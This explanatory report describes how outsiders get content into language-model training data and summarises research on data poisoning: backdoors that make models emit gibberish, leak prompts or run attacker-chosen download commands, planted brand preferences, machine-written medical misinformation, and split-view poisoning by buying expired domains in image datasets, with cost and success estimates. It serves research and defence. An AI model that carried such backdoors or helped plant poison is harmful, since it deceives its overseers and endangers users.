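# How outsiders can place content in the training data of future AI models

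## How outside content reaches a training set

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities by training on text, much of it written by people outside the companies that build them. These people publish web pages, edit encyclopedias, share code, post on forums, write example answers for pay and type messages to the assistants themselves. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a corpus of trillions of tokens. Post-training then uses example answers, preference ratings and graded tasks to turn the pretrained model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer.

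An outsider is anyone without authorised access to a lab's training systems, including paid data contractors and ordinary users. Planted content is material that an outsider publishes or submits so that a future model will train on it. Motives include promotion, propaganda, fraud, protest, research and the hope of making future models better.

Poisoning, a narrower term, means planting content to make a model behave wrongly or serve the planter's ends. Some poisoning installs a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models that wrote gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. Other poisoning needs no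 trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models on text that praised one carmaker, aircraft manufacturer or vaccine maker over a rival, and measured whether the models favoured the praised company.

### Crawling and storage

A page on a small website can enter pretraining data directly only after a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, fetches it. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). Most published corpora start instead from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit has been building since 2007. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (2026), by Common Crawl engineers Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano, traces the web portions of the training data for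 GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM back to this archive.

The archive grows by roughly one crawl a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the August crawl ran for two weeks and captured 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains. About 0.7 billion of the addresses had not been visited by any earlier crawl, so new pages enter the archive in large numbers.

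Whether Common Crawl picks up a new page depends mostly on links. The engineer Sebastian Nagel explained on Common Crawl's mailing list that the crawler chooses its starting points by drawing a sample from each registered domain (Allison, 2024, *URL seeds?*). The size of the sample depends on the domain's harmonic centrality, a score that rises when many other sites can reach the domain in a few links. Asked later how much of the open web the archive covers, Rich Skrenta of Common Crawl replied that each crawl is a sample and "by no means comprehensive" (Allison, 2025, *CC as % of the web?*).

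A monthly crawl can miss much of a small site. Suganthan Mohanadasan, writing in Search Engine Journal, found 42 of the 97 pages on a personal site in the July 2026 crawl, and one article in only one of the last twelve crawls. This is only one site, and the July count may overstate the gap. Common Crawl (2026) has explained that its crawler estimates how often each page changes and revisits static pages less and less often, so a page missing in July may have been archived in March. Corpus builders who combine many crawls would still find it.

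Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano tried to estimate coverage with mathematics that ecologists use to count animals. They treated each crawl as a draw from an urn whose contents partly change between draws. A single uniform population did not fit the crawls of 2020 to 2025. A better fit was a model in which the crawler always reaches a stable core of about 40 percent of domains and only sometimes reaches domains in a shifting remainder. The estimate concerns domains, not pages. A domain in the core may still have thousands of pages that the crawler never fetches, and no later filter can recover them.

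Site owners can also block the crawler, sometimes without knowing it. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, warns search marketers that some hosting and security services now block AI crawlers by default. Burns, who works for the Common Crawl Foundation, writes, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model." That overstates the case, because labs also run their own crawlers and buy or commission other data, but it shows that trying to get into training data is already an ordinary marketing goal.

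### Extraction and filtering

Common Crawl stores each page as raw HTML and as plain text extracted automatically from it. Penedo and colleagues found that the plain-text version kept too many menus and too much boilerplate. They ran trafilatura, an open-source extraction tool, on the raw HTML instead, and small test models trained on the result did better. Extraction matters to a planter because it may remove text that visitors can see on the page. Online advertising is the clearest case. An advertiser can put words on thousands of sites at once, but programmatic ads load by script, and Common Crawl's crawler saves pages without running their scripts. Graf and colleagues found only empty placeholders where the ads would have been.

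The archive does little cleaning. Mozilla Foundation (2024) reported that Common Crawl deliberately leaves in even hate speech so that researchers can study it. Whoever builds a corpus has to clean the data, in a series of steps called the curation pipeline. A typical pipeline starts with a blocklist of spam and adult sites. It then drops pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and uses a small classifier to identify the language. For an English corpus, the language step alone removes more than half the material. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40 percent of extracted documents passed FineWeb's English filter. The builders of FineWeb2 started from the other 60 percent to make a corpus in other languages.

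Developers then assess the text's quality. Older pipelines used crude rules. C4, an early and still influential corpus built from a single 2019 crawl, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo and colleagues tried that rule on its own, it removed around 30 percent of tokens. Newer pipelines use classifiers trained on samples of good and ordinary text. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a further step, in which language models score each document for qualities such as factual accuracy, information density and safety.

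A filter that scores factual accuracy could in principle catch a false claim. Most other filters check for spam, gibberish and bad writing, so they would catch a planted paragraph without these flaws only by luck. They also usually score whole documents, so a short insertion in a good article gets the article's score. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

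### Duplicates and the final mix

The web repeats itself enormously, and so does an archive that visits the same pages for years. *CuraWeb* (2026), which covers crawls from 2013 to 2024, reports that removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its numbers for every step of Dolma 3, the corpus behind its open model Olmo 3, and *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these counts for the web portion:

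| Stage | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Captures from 104 crawls, up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and English filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

A distinct web page's chance of inclusion must be higher than the 1.2 percent obtained by dividing the last number by the first, because the first number counts a page again for each crawl that captured it. About a third of the documents that remained after the duplicate checks reached the final mix. The odds for a planted page depend on where it appears and how it is written, so neither fraction gives them.

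What a planter gains from repeating a text also depends on how the pipeline treats duplicates. Dolma 3 compares documents across all its crawls, so a thousand identical copies of a text should be reduced to one. From each cluster of near copies, it keeps the version with the latest crawl date. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls, removes duplicates only within each crawl, so a page that several crawls captured can appear several times. Penedo and colleagues chose this method after trying to remove duplicates across crawls. That had removed up to 90 percent of the oldest crawls, and in the crawl they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more ads and lists of keywords.

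The DCLM dataset, from Li, Fang and colleagues' *DataComp-LM* (2024), draws all its documents from Common Crawl, as FineWeb does. Dolma 3 gets 97 percent of its available documents from Common Crawl and the rest from other sources, so its builders have to decide how much of each source to use. For Olmo 3, they trained many tiny models on different blends, tested each one, and fitted a formula to the results to predict the best blend. Web pages ended up as 76 percent of training tokens and academic PDFs as 14 percent. Code made up 7 percent, after the builders repeated a pool of 137 billion tokens to reach 409 billion. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04 percent. A planted document may therefore be used several times in training if it is in a favoured source, or not at all if it is in a low-scoring part of the web.

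Olmo 3 then went through a second, much smaller pretraining stage on 100 billion tokens, which combined the best of the earlier material with exercises in mathematics, code and following instructions. A document in a small, late mix like this makes up a larger share of the training data at that stage than it would in the earlier, larger mix.

Someone who plants a page should expect to wait at least several months, and possibly years, before a model trained on it is released, and cannot choose which model uses it. Olmo 3's report appeared in December 2025, but its web data stop at the end of 2024 and its copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2023. The gap was shorter for JoyAI-LLM Flash, whose web data run up to October 2025 and whose report appeared in April 2026.

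### Post-training data

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous ones. Post-training teaches it to do both, and outsiders supply material more directly at this stage. Post-training usually starts with example answers, where a person or another model writes a good reply to a request and the model trains to imitate it. In a second kind of training, someone compares two replies and marks the better one, and training makes replies of the preferred kind more likely. In a third kind, the model attempts a graded task, such as a programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training reinforces whatever scored well. An outsider who writes the problem or the checker therefore influences what counts as success without writing any of the answer. Olmo 3 went through all three kinds of training in that order.

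Contractors and specialist vendors do some of this work. Users also contribute when a lab trains on their conversations or their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An outsider using these routes doesn't have to wait for a public crawl, and there is far less other data to dilute their contribution. But they need to get hired or have a conversation selected, and a lab can check contributors in ways it cannot check the web. Souly and colleagues consider it possible for an adversary to infiltrate a contractor workforce, and add that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied the practicality of poisoning web data.

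### Training and live search

An assistant can repeat a planted claim without having trained on it, because many assistants search the web while composing an answer and draw on what they find. A planted page may therefore reach a user through either training or search. A search tool can pick up a page soon after an index lists it, and stops using it once the page disappears. Training takes months to absorb a page, and deleting the page afterwards does not change a model that has already learned from it, so removing the page's influence may require training the model again.

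The difference also matters when testing whether a story was in a model's training data. If a chatbot repeats a propaganda story with search switched on, the story can be found by searching, but this is weak evidence that it was in the training data. A better test is to turn search off, or to ask a model whose training data end before the story first appeared. If that older model repeats the story only when it can search, training was not the source.

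### The chance that an attempt succeeds

The stages of the pipeline combine into one number, the inclusion probability: the chance that a single attempt to plant content ends with that content in the final corpus. Graf and colleagues break it down as follows, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(included) = P(placed) × P(captured | placed) × P(not filtered | placed and captured)

The first term is the chance that the outsider gets the content onto a page. The second is the chance that a crawler fetches the page and that extraction keeps the text. The third is the chance that the text survives every later step, from language filters to the sampling of the final mix. An outsider who wants n documents in the corpus needs, on average, n / P(included) attempts.

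Suppose, for illustration, that placing the content succeeds half the time, that crawling and extraction preserve one placed text in five, and that one in ten of those gets through the filters. Then P(included) is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.01, so 10,000 attempts would yield 100 included documents on average. If every attempt succeeds or fails independently, though, nearly half of all campaigns of that size would yield fewer than 100. Making 12,200 attempts would cut that risk to about 2 percent.

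Real attempts are rarely independent. A single new blocklist entry can remove all of a campaign's pages, and if the planted texts are alike, deduplication may leave only one copy, however many passed the earlier steps. The first term also depends on what counts as an attempt. It is much higher if someone first picks out pages that accept contributions than if they try pages at random, since many of those offer nowhere to post. The filter rate has to be measured on pages like the planted ones, because a rate measured on the whole web mostly reflects how much spam the web contains.

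Because the terms multiply, a route fails if any one of them is near zero, as with the advertisements that never reach the archived text. For web comments, Graf and colleagues estimate the product at roughly one in a thousand, using Common Crawl and the Dolma 3 filters. They caution that the large labs' crawlers and filters may behave differently. The formula also applies to post-training if the terms are reinterpreted. Placing content then means getting work accepted or a conversation recorded, capture means that the lab selects it for training, and filtering includes any review the lab applies to its contributors.

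## How much planted content it takes to change a model

The number of attempts a planter needs depends on the inclusion probability and on how many planted documents must reach the corpus before a model changes. To find the second number, researchers mix planted text into their own training sets and train models on them. In early experiments, researchers reported the amount as a poison rate, the share of training tokens that comes from planted content. In a corpus the size of FineWeb, which has 15 trillion tokens, a rate of 0.1 percent means 15 billion planted tokens. The volume of other text protects large models if changing them takes a fixed share of planted tokens, but not if it takes a fixed number of documents. In that case, a larger corpus also gives the planter more places to put those documents.

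### Early evidence that poison can persist

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to plant text in pretraining data and then check whether its effect outlasted post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 100 billion tokens each. Planted text made up 0.1 percent of those tokens, or 100 million. The researchers then used clean example answers and preference comparisons to turn the models into chatbots.

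The study tested four aims, with separate models for each. Three were backdoors, meant to make a model respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating the private instructions in its prompt, or complying with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger. Its planted text favoured one product over another or asserted a false fact, across 100 pairs of products and facts.

After post-training, the gibberish backdoor worked on up to 100 percent of prompts containing the trigger. Under a hand-written attack, poisoned models with more than a billion parameters repeated more of their prompts than clean models did. The planted preferences and false facts also measurably biased the models. The backdoor for harmful requests did not persist. When the trigger was present, the models often produced incoherent text instead of harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been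 too weak to learn the behaviour in the first place.

The researchers then planted less content for the gibberish attack, their most effective. The attack still clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent of the corpus, or 1 million tokens. Because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, the number of planted tokens and their share of the corpus fell together. The experiment therefore could not show which mattered.

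### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models to separate the effect of the number of planted documents from the effect of their share of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient for a given amount of computing. The largest model was therefore trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through each corpus. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

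The attack again aimed to make models produce gibberish after a trigger, because researchers can measure this in a pretrained model without post-training it first. They compared the perplexity of each model's continuations of 300 excerpts with and without the trigger. Perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable, and a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. The attack failed with 100 planted documents, but with 250, models of every size ended training with a rise of more than 200.

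The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's corpus and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. The backdoor still worked in the largest model, even though the share was more than twenty times smaller. It also appeared after each model had trained on a similar number of planted documents. Anthropic, whose researchers collaborated on the study, published a summary with charts showing that the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models changed little for the first 100 or so planted documents, then deteriorated steeply.

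Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text and explain why dilution matters so little. Clean text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on it probably does little to make the model unlearn the response.

They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters, using poison rates from 0.1 to 5 percent. Success again depended on the number of planted samples the model had read. But the model needed more of them when many fell into the same batch, the group of samples it processes before each adjustment of its parameters. This may be because it needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

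### Poison in fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that success still depended mainly on the number of planted ones. The formula they fitted to the results is

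S = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^p)

where S is the success rate, n the size of the dataset and p the number of planted examples. As p grows, the exponent approaches zero, and the size of the dataset stops mattering. According to this formula, a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. The authors caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so these figures illustrate the trend and do not set a threshold.

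They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to give GPT-3.5-turbo the language-switching backdoor. Between 50 and 90 planted examples made the backdoor work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. With the smallest dataset, adjusting the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the model, changed the number of planted examples needed from 20 to 90.

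Fine-tuning can also undo a backdoor. When all the planted examples came at the start, later clean examples eventually reduced the Llama backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. In a separate test, the researchers trained models with the language-switching backdoor to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. A developer who does not know what to look for has to rely on general post-training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether that has the same effect under realistic conditions.

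The study does not show that 250 documents would affect today's largest models. Those documents' 420,000 tokens would make up 0.0000028 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus, and the smallest share tested was nearly 60 times larger. The pretraining experiments also covered only two simple behaviours. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for harder aims such as inserting flaws into code. It adds that a planter's main difficulty is getting chosen text into a training set at all, rather than the exact number of documents needed.

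### Agents that ran a planted command

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could achieve a more dangerous aim, making an agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program the attacker chooses.

The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens, mostly FineWeb text, with 100 million planted tokens (0.1 percent). Post-training then used only clean data to train the models to work in a computer's command line, in three steps: example answers, preference comparisons and graded command-line tasks.

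The researchers tested two types of trigger, each on about 1,000 requests. They ran every request 32 times and counted it as a success for the attacker if the command appeared at least once. Their reasoning was that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker would need only one success. The averages after all post-training were:

| Model size | Stronger trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Stronger trigger, single try | Weaker trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Weaker trigger, single try |
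|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The weaker trigger's successes clustered on a few requests. If every try had had the same 1.8 percent chance, about 44 percent of requests would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5 percent did. Results also varied between training runs. With the stronger trigger, results for the three models with 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24 to 84 percent.

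The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. After post-training, they issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of tries when the trigger was absent, and clean models never issued it.

Post-training made this backdoor more effective. For the largest model and the stronger trigger, success in 32 tries rose from 30 percent after pretraining to 92 percent after training on example answers, and the two later steps barely changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests, and that the planted behaviour could appear once clean training taught it that format.

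Lower rates weakened the attack sharply. Hu and colleagues tested these rates on the largest model with the weaker trigger, with one training run per rate. The command appeared for 20 percent of requests at a rate of 0.1 percent and for 0.8 percent of requests at 0.01 percent, or 10 million tokens. At 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, it appeared for 1.4 percent of requests, a slight rise that they attribute to noise. The 1.4 percent figure comes from 32 tries per request; in a single try, the command appeared about 7 times in 10,000. It never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor had probably survived, though it was very weak.

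Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every setting. But they tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for that forecast. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how such a backdoor would be affected by the extra pretraining stage in many current recipes, which uses a small mix of high-quality text.

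### Brand preferences that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend when they planted a preference for one company over its rival. For each of three pairs of companies, they wrote 60 short questions with answers favouring one side, then planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They then tested whether each model gave a higher probability to an answer praising the favoured company than to the same answer with the names swapped.

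At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, the planted text shifted the pretrained models by 19 to 21 percentage points towards the favoured company. At 0.001 percent, about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, it still shifted that model by 11 points.

Most of this shift disappeared once the researchers trained the models on clean example answers, a step known as instruction tuning. At the 0.1 percent rate, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent. The largest model ended up 2 to 3 points from its clean counterpart at every rate. A hundredfold increase in planted text barely changed the remaining shift, which suggests that much of it was noise.

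Even the shifts in the pretrained models may overstate what a real campaign could achieve. The planted share consisted of forty short texts, repeated, so the largest model must have been trained on each one hundreds of times even at the lowest rate. Deduplication would remove many such copies from a real corpus. Graf and colleagues also tested planted text that had no speaker labels and was therefore harder for a filter to recognise. It shifted the pretrained models almost as much, but no effect remained in the largest model after instruction tuning.

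### Why one effect lasted and another faded

The two experiments differ in many ways. Model size alone cannot explain the results, because the surviving effect grew with size in the agents and shrank with size in the brand experiment. The agent experiment counted any success in 32 tries, which picks up rare behaviour, whereas Graf and colleagues measured how far models leaned, on average, towards one of two prepared answers. That difference accounts for part of the gap, but the largest agent's backdoor was strong by either standard, because it ran the command on half of its individual tries with the stronger trigger.

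The content of post-training may matter more. Clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do little to correct the model's response to it, and in the agents' case they taught the skill needed to carry out the planted command. A brand preference, by contrast, has to appear in answers to ordinary questions, which instruction tuning changes directly.

Zhang and colleagues' results count against this explanation because their planted preferences survived. The amount of planted text probably doesn't explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues split 100 million tokens among 100 pairs, an average of 1 million each, while Graf and colleagues used about 52 million tokens for a single pair in their largest model at the same rate. But Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters, used different post-training data and covered many more comparisons. Putting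 Zhang and colleagues' poisoned models through the instruction tuning that Graf and colleagues used would show whether the post-training data made the difference.

### False medical advice and the price of writing it

For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues trained models after replacing part of the training text with machine-written articles containing false medical advice. They began with poison rates of 0.5 and 1 percent, then looked for the lowest rate that still did harm. Replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, 2,000 articles in all, increased harmful content by 4.8 percent, a result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. The poisoned models matched clean ones on standard benchmarks.

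The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* reports that generating 50,000 articles, averaging 600 tokens each, cost less than $100. At that price, 2,000 articles would cost less than $4.

They also estimated, TechSpot reports, that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and still cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the articles must make up a fixed share of the training text, so 20 times as much text requires 20 times as many articles. If the attack instead needs a fixed number of articles, however large the training set, 2,000 would be enough. Nobody trained a poisoned model of that size to find out, but the cost would be under $100 either way. That covers only writing the articles, not getting them onto pages that will be crawled and pass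 filtering.

Alber and colleagues judged harm by having their models complete phrases about medical topics and reading hundreds of the resulting passages. The models had been pretrained but not trained as assistants, so the results provide little evidence about whether false medical advice would persist after instruction tuning, which removed most of the planted brand preferences.

### Whether 250 documents is a fair threshold

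The figure of 250 documents is fair for a simple backdoor in a pretrained model of up to 13 billion parameters, but not for every aim. Experiments with roughly half a million to a million planted tokens had very different results:

| Planted behaviour | Largest model tested | Planted tokens | Share of corpus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Reliable before post-training |
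| Gibberish after a trigger | 7 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | Clear after post-training |
| Vaccine misinformation | 4 billion | 1 million | 0.001% | 4.8% more harmful content before post-training |
| Preference for a company | 1.3 billion | 520,000 | 0.001% | 11 points before instruction tuning, 2 after |
| Running a command, weaker trigger | 4 billion | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% of requests in 32 tries, after post-training |

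Hu and colleagues planted 250 documents in each of five training runs, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, and the finished agents never issued the planted command. But their documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of the amount Souly and colleagues used. Runs with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. Across four such runs, the success rate in 32 tries was between 0 and 1.4 percent. The command backdoor therefore needed far more text than the gibberish one, whether measured in documents or tokens.

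It is also uncertain whether the harder aim takes a fixed number of planted documents, regardless of the size of the model and its training data. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, issued the command for 21 percent of requests. The 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of documents, did so for 0.8 percent. If only the number of documents mattered, the two rates should have been similar. Each result comes from a single run, and runs vary widely, so the difference casts doubt on a fixed number but does not rule it out.

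The threshold may also depend on document length. Souly and colleagues varied the number of planted documents but not their average length, so their results do not show whether the number of documents or the number of tokens matters more. If a short web comment contains 50 tokens, 250 comments would contain 12,500 tokens, about 3 percent of the amount in the original experiment. Matching that amount would take about 8,400 comments. Graf and colleagues used 250 as the target when they estimated the work of planting comments, so their estimate may be too low.

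Making a model produce gibberish is the aim with the best evidence that a small amount of planted text is enough, but that text is also among the easiest to filter out. Someone who wants their text to survive curation may therefore have to choose an aim that requires more text, or one whose effects post-training tends to erase.

These differences greatly change how many documents a planter must try to place. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of getting a document into the corpus, placing 250 documents takes 250,000 attempts on average. The main agent experiment planted 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents of the length it used. Placing that many at the same odds would take 500 million attempts. A planter could reduce that number by finding a route with better odds, or by reaching fine-tuning data, where fewer than 100 examples changed a model.

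## Expired web domains

An outsider can place content in training data by taking over a page that a dataset already lists. This is possible when the dataset contains only web addresses, because everyone who uses it must download the content again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues introduced the term "split-view poisoning" in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) for changing what an address serves after someone has compiled a dataset that lists it.

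### Datasets that are lists of addresses

Most datasets of this kind pair images with captions. To build one, curators typically extract image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, download the images once to filter them, and publish only a table of addresses, captions and other details. LAION-5B, a set of about 5 billion pairs from the German nonprofit LAION, works this way. The main reasons are copyright, privacy and the size of the images, which would fill several hundred terabytes. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their leaked medical records in LAION-5B. One of the dataset's developers answered that the website hosting the records was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images".

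*DataComp* (2023) introduced an even larger collection, CommonPool, with 12.8 billion pairs. Its users run a script that downloads each image from its original address. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a collection whose maintainers instead store the images themselves, which they can do because they understand the images to be in the public domain.

An address in such a table stays the same, but whoever controls the website can change the content there. The owner may resize a picture, replace it or take the site down. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, a stranger can gain control of every address on it.

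### How a lapsed domain changes hands

The holder of a domain name leases it and has to keep renewing the lease. The security company Infoblox lists common reasons for a lapse: a missed email, a closed business, a merger that leaves nobody responsible, or the departure of the employee who handled renewals. Rules differ between endings such as .com and .de, but the holder usually gets some time to recover the name. After that, the name goes to auction or returns to the open market, where anyone can register it.

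Infoblox counted about 65,000 re-registrations a day in the first half of 2026, about a fifth of all new registrations. It had once lost one of its own domains this way, and the new holder asked for $40,000 to return it. Many buyers are investors who hope to resell the names. Infoblox could not reliably determine how many of the names went into active use.

Old web addresses can continue to receive requests for years. In one of Infoblox's cases, major media sites still had a marketing service's addresses in their pages after the service's domain expired. The addresses returned nothing until February 2026, when a malware operator bought the domain and began redirecting the sites' visitors. Split-view poisoning exploits the same kind of leftover address, but in a dataset instead of a web page.

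### What the domains would have cost

Carlini and colleagues examined ten datasets, then added three newer ones before the final version of their paper. Three of the original ten link photographs of faces to names, and the other seven pair images with captions. For each dataset, the researchers measured how many images were on expired domains. They also calculated what share of the images a buyer could control by spending $1,000 on domains that registrars offered for sale. They left out domains held by resellers, which often cost much more.

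| Dataset | Release | Images | On expired domains | Available for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 million | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 million | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1.3 billion | 0.37% | 0.02% |
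| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The paper's running text gives a slightly different range for the original ten, 0.02 to 0.79 percent, perhaps because the authors updated the prices in only one place.

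The paper's best-known estimate is that $60 would have bought a year's control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Elsewhere the paper extends the $60 figure to every dataset, but this seems hard to reconcile with its table, in which $1,000 buys only "at least 0.01%" of three of them. The figure is most reliable for LAION-400M and COYO-700M, the two datasets named in the abstract.

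Larger shares cost more per image, because a buyer starts with the domains that offer the most images per dollar. For LAION-400M, $1,000 could buy control of at least 0.05 percent of the images, about five times as many as $60 could. Expired domains could never have given a buyer more than 0.71 percent of that dataset, because other people still held the remaining domains.

Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but a dataset can be exposed from the day it is released. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images. Its curators had spent nearly a year collecting it, long enough for some of the domains collected first to lapse.

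### Who still downloads the images

A swapped image reaches only people who download the dataset after the swap. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests. Their server returned an error in place of every image, so they poisoned nothing. It received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers therefore counted a download only if a single internet address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's images on their domains, including some from each of the six. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for that dataset.

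By this strict test, they logged more than 800 downloads over six months. They counted at least 29 downloads a month for CC-3M, but only 2 to 7 for each of the three datasets of billion-image scale. People rarely download those datasets whole and tend to use smaller subsets.

Researchers still download images from lists of web addresses. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports retrieving 283 million images from DataComp's addresses, 76 percent of those attempted. *Theia* (2026) describes downloading part of Incidents1M, an image collection whose public release contains only labels and addresses. The download tool checked that each file was intact, which would catch an error page saved as an image but not a different image at the same address.

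Hong and colleagues report that people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. These downloads were of tables of image addresses, including smaller subsets, so many fewer people may have fetched the actual images.

### Whether swapped images would change a model

Someone who takes over a domain can change the images but not the captions, because the dataset itself contains the captions. To test whether changing the images alone would be enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. CLIP models learn to match images with text, and other systems use them to classify and filter images.

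The researchers chose ten labels, such as "apple". For each label, they replaced the images for 1,000 captions containing that word with one unrelated picture, which changed 0.00025 percent of the dataset. The trained model then gave the picture the false label in six of the ten cases. In a second test, they tried to make an image filter treat ten harmless pictures as unsafe and succeeded with nine. The domains for each set of ten would have cost at most $1,000.

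Both tests used the same training run of one CLIP model. CLIP models do not write text, so the results are not evidence that the method would change a chatbot's answers. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) explains that LAION's curators used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its caption. That check could not catch images swapped afterwards, but a developer who repeated it after downloading the data would probably discard many swapped images that no longer matched their captions.

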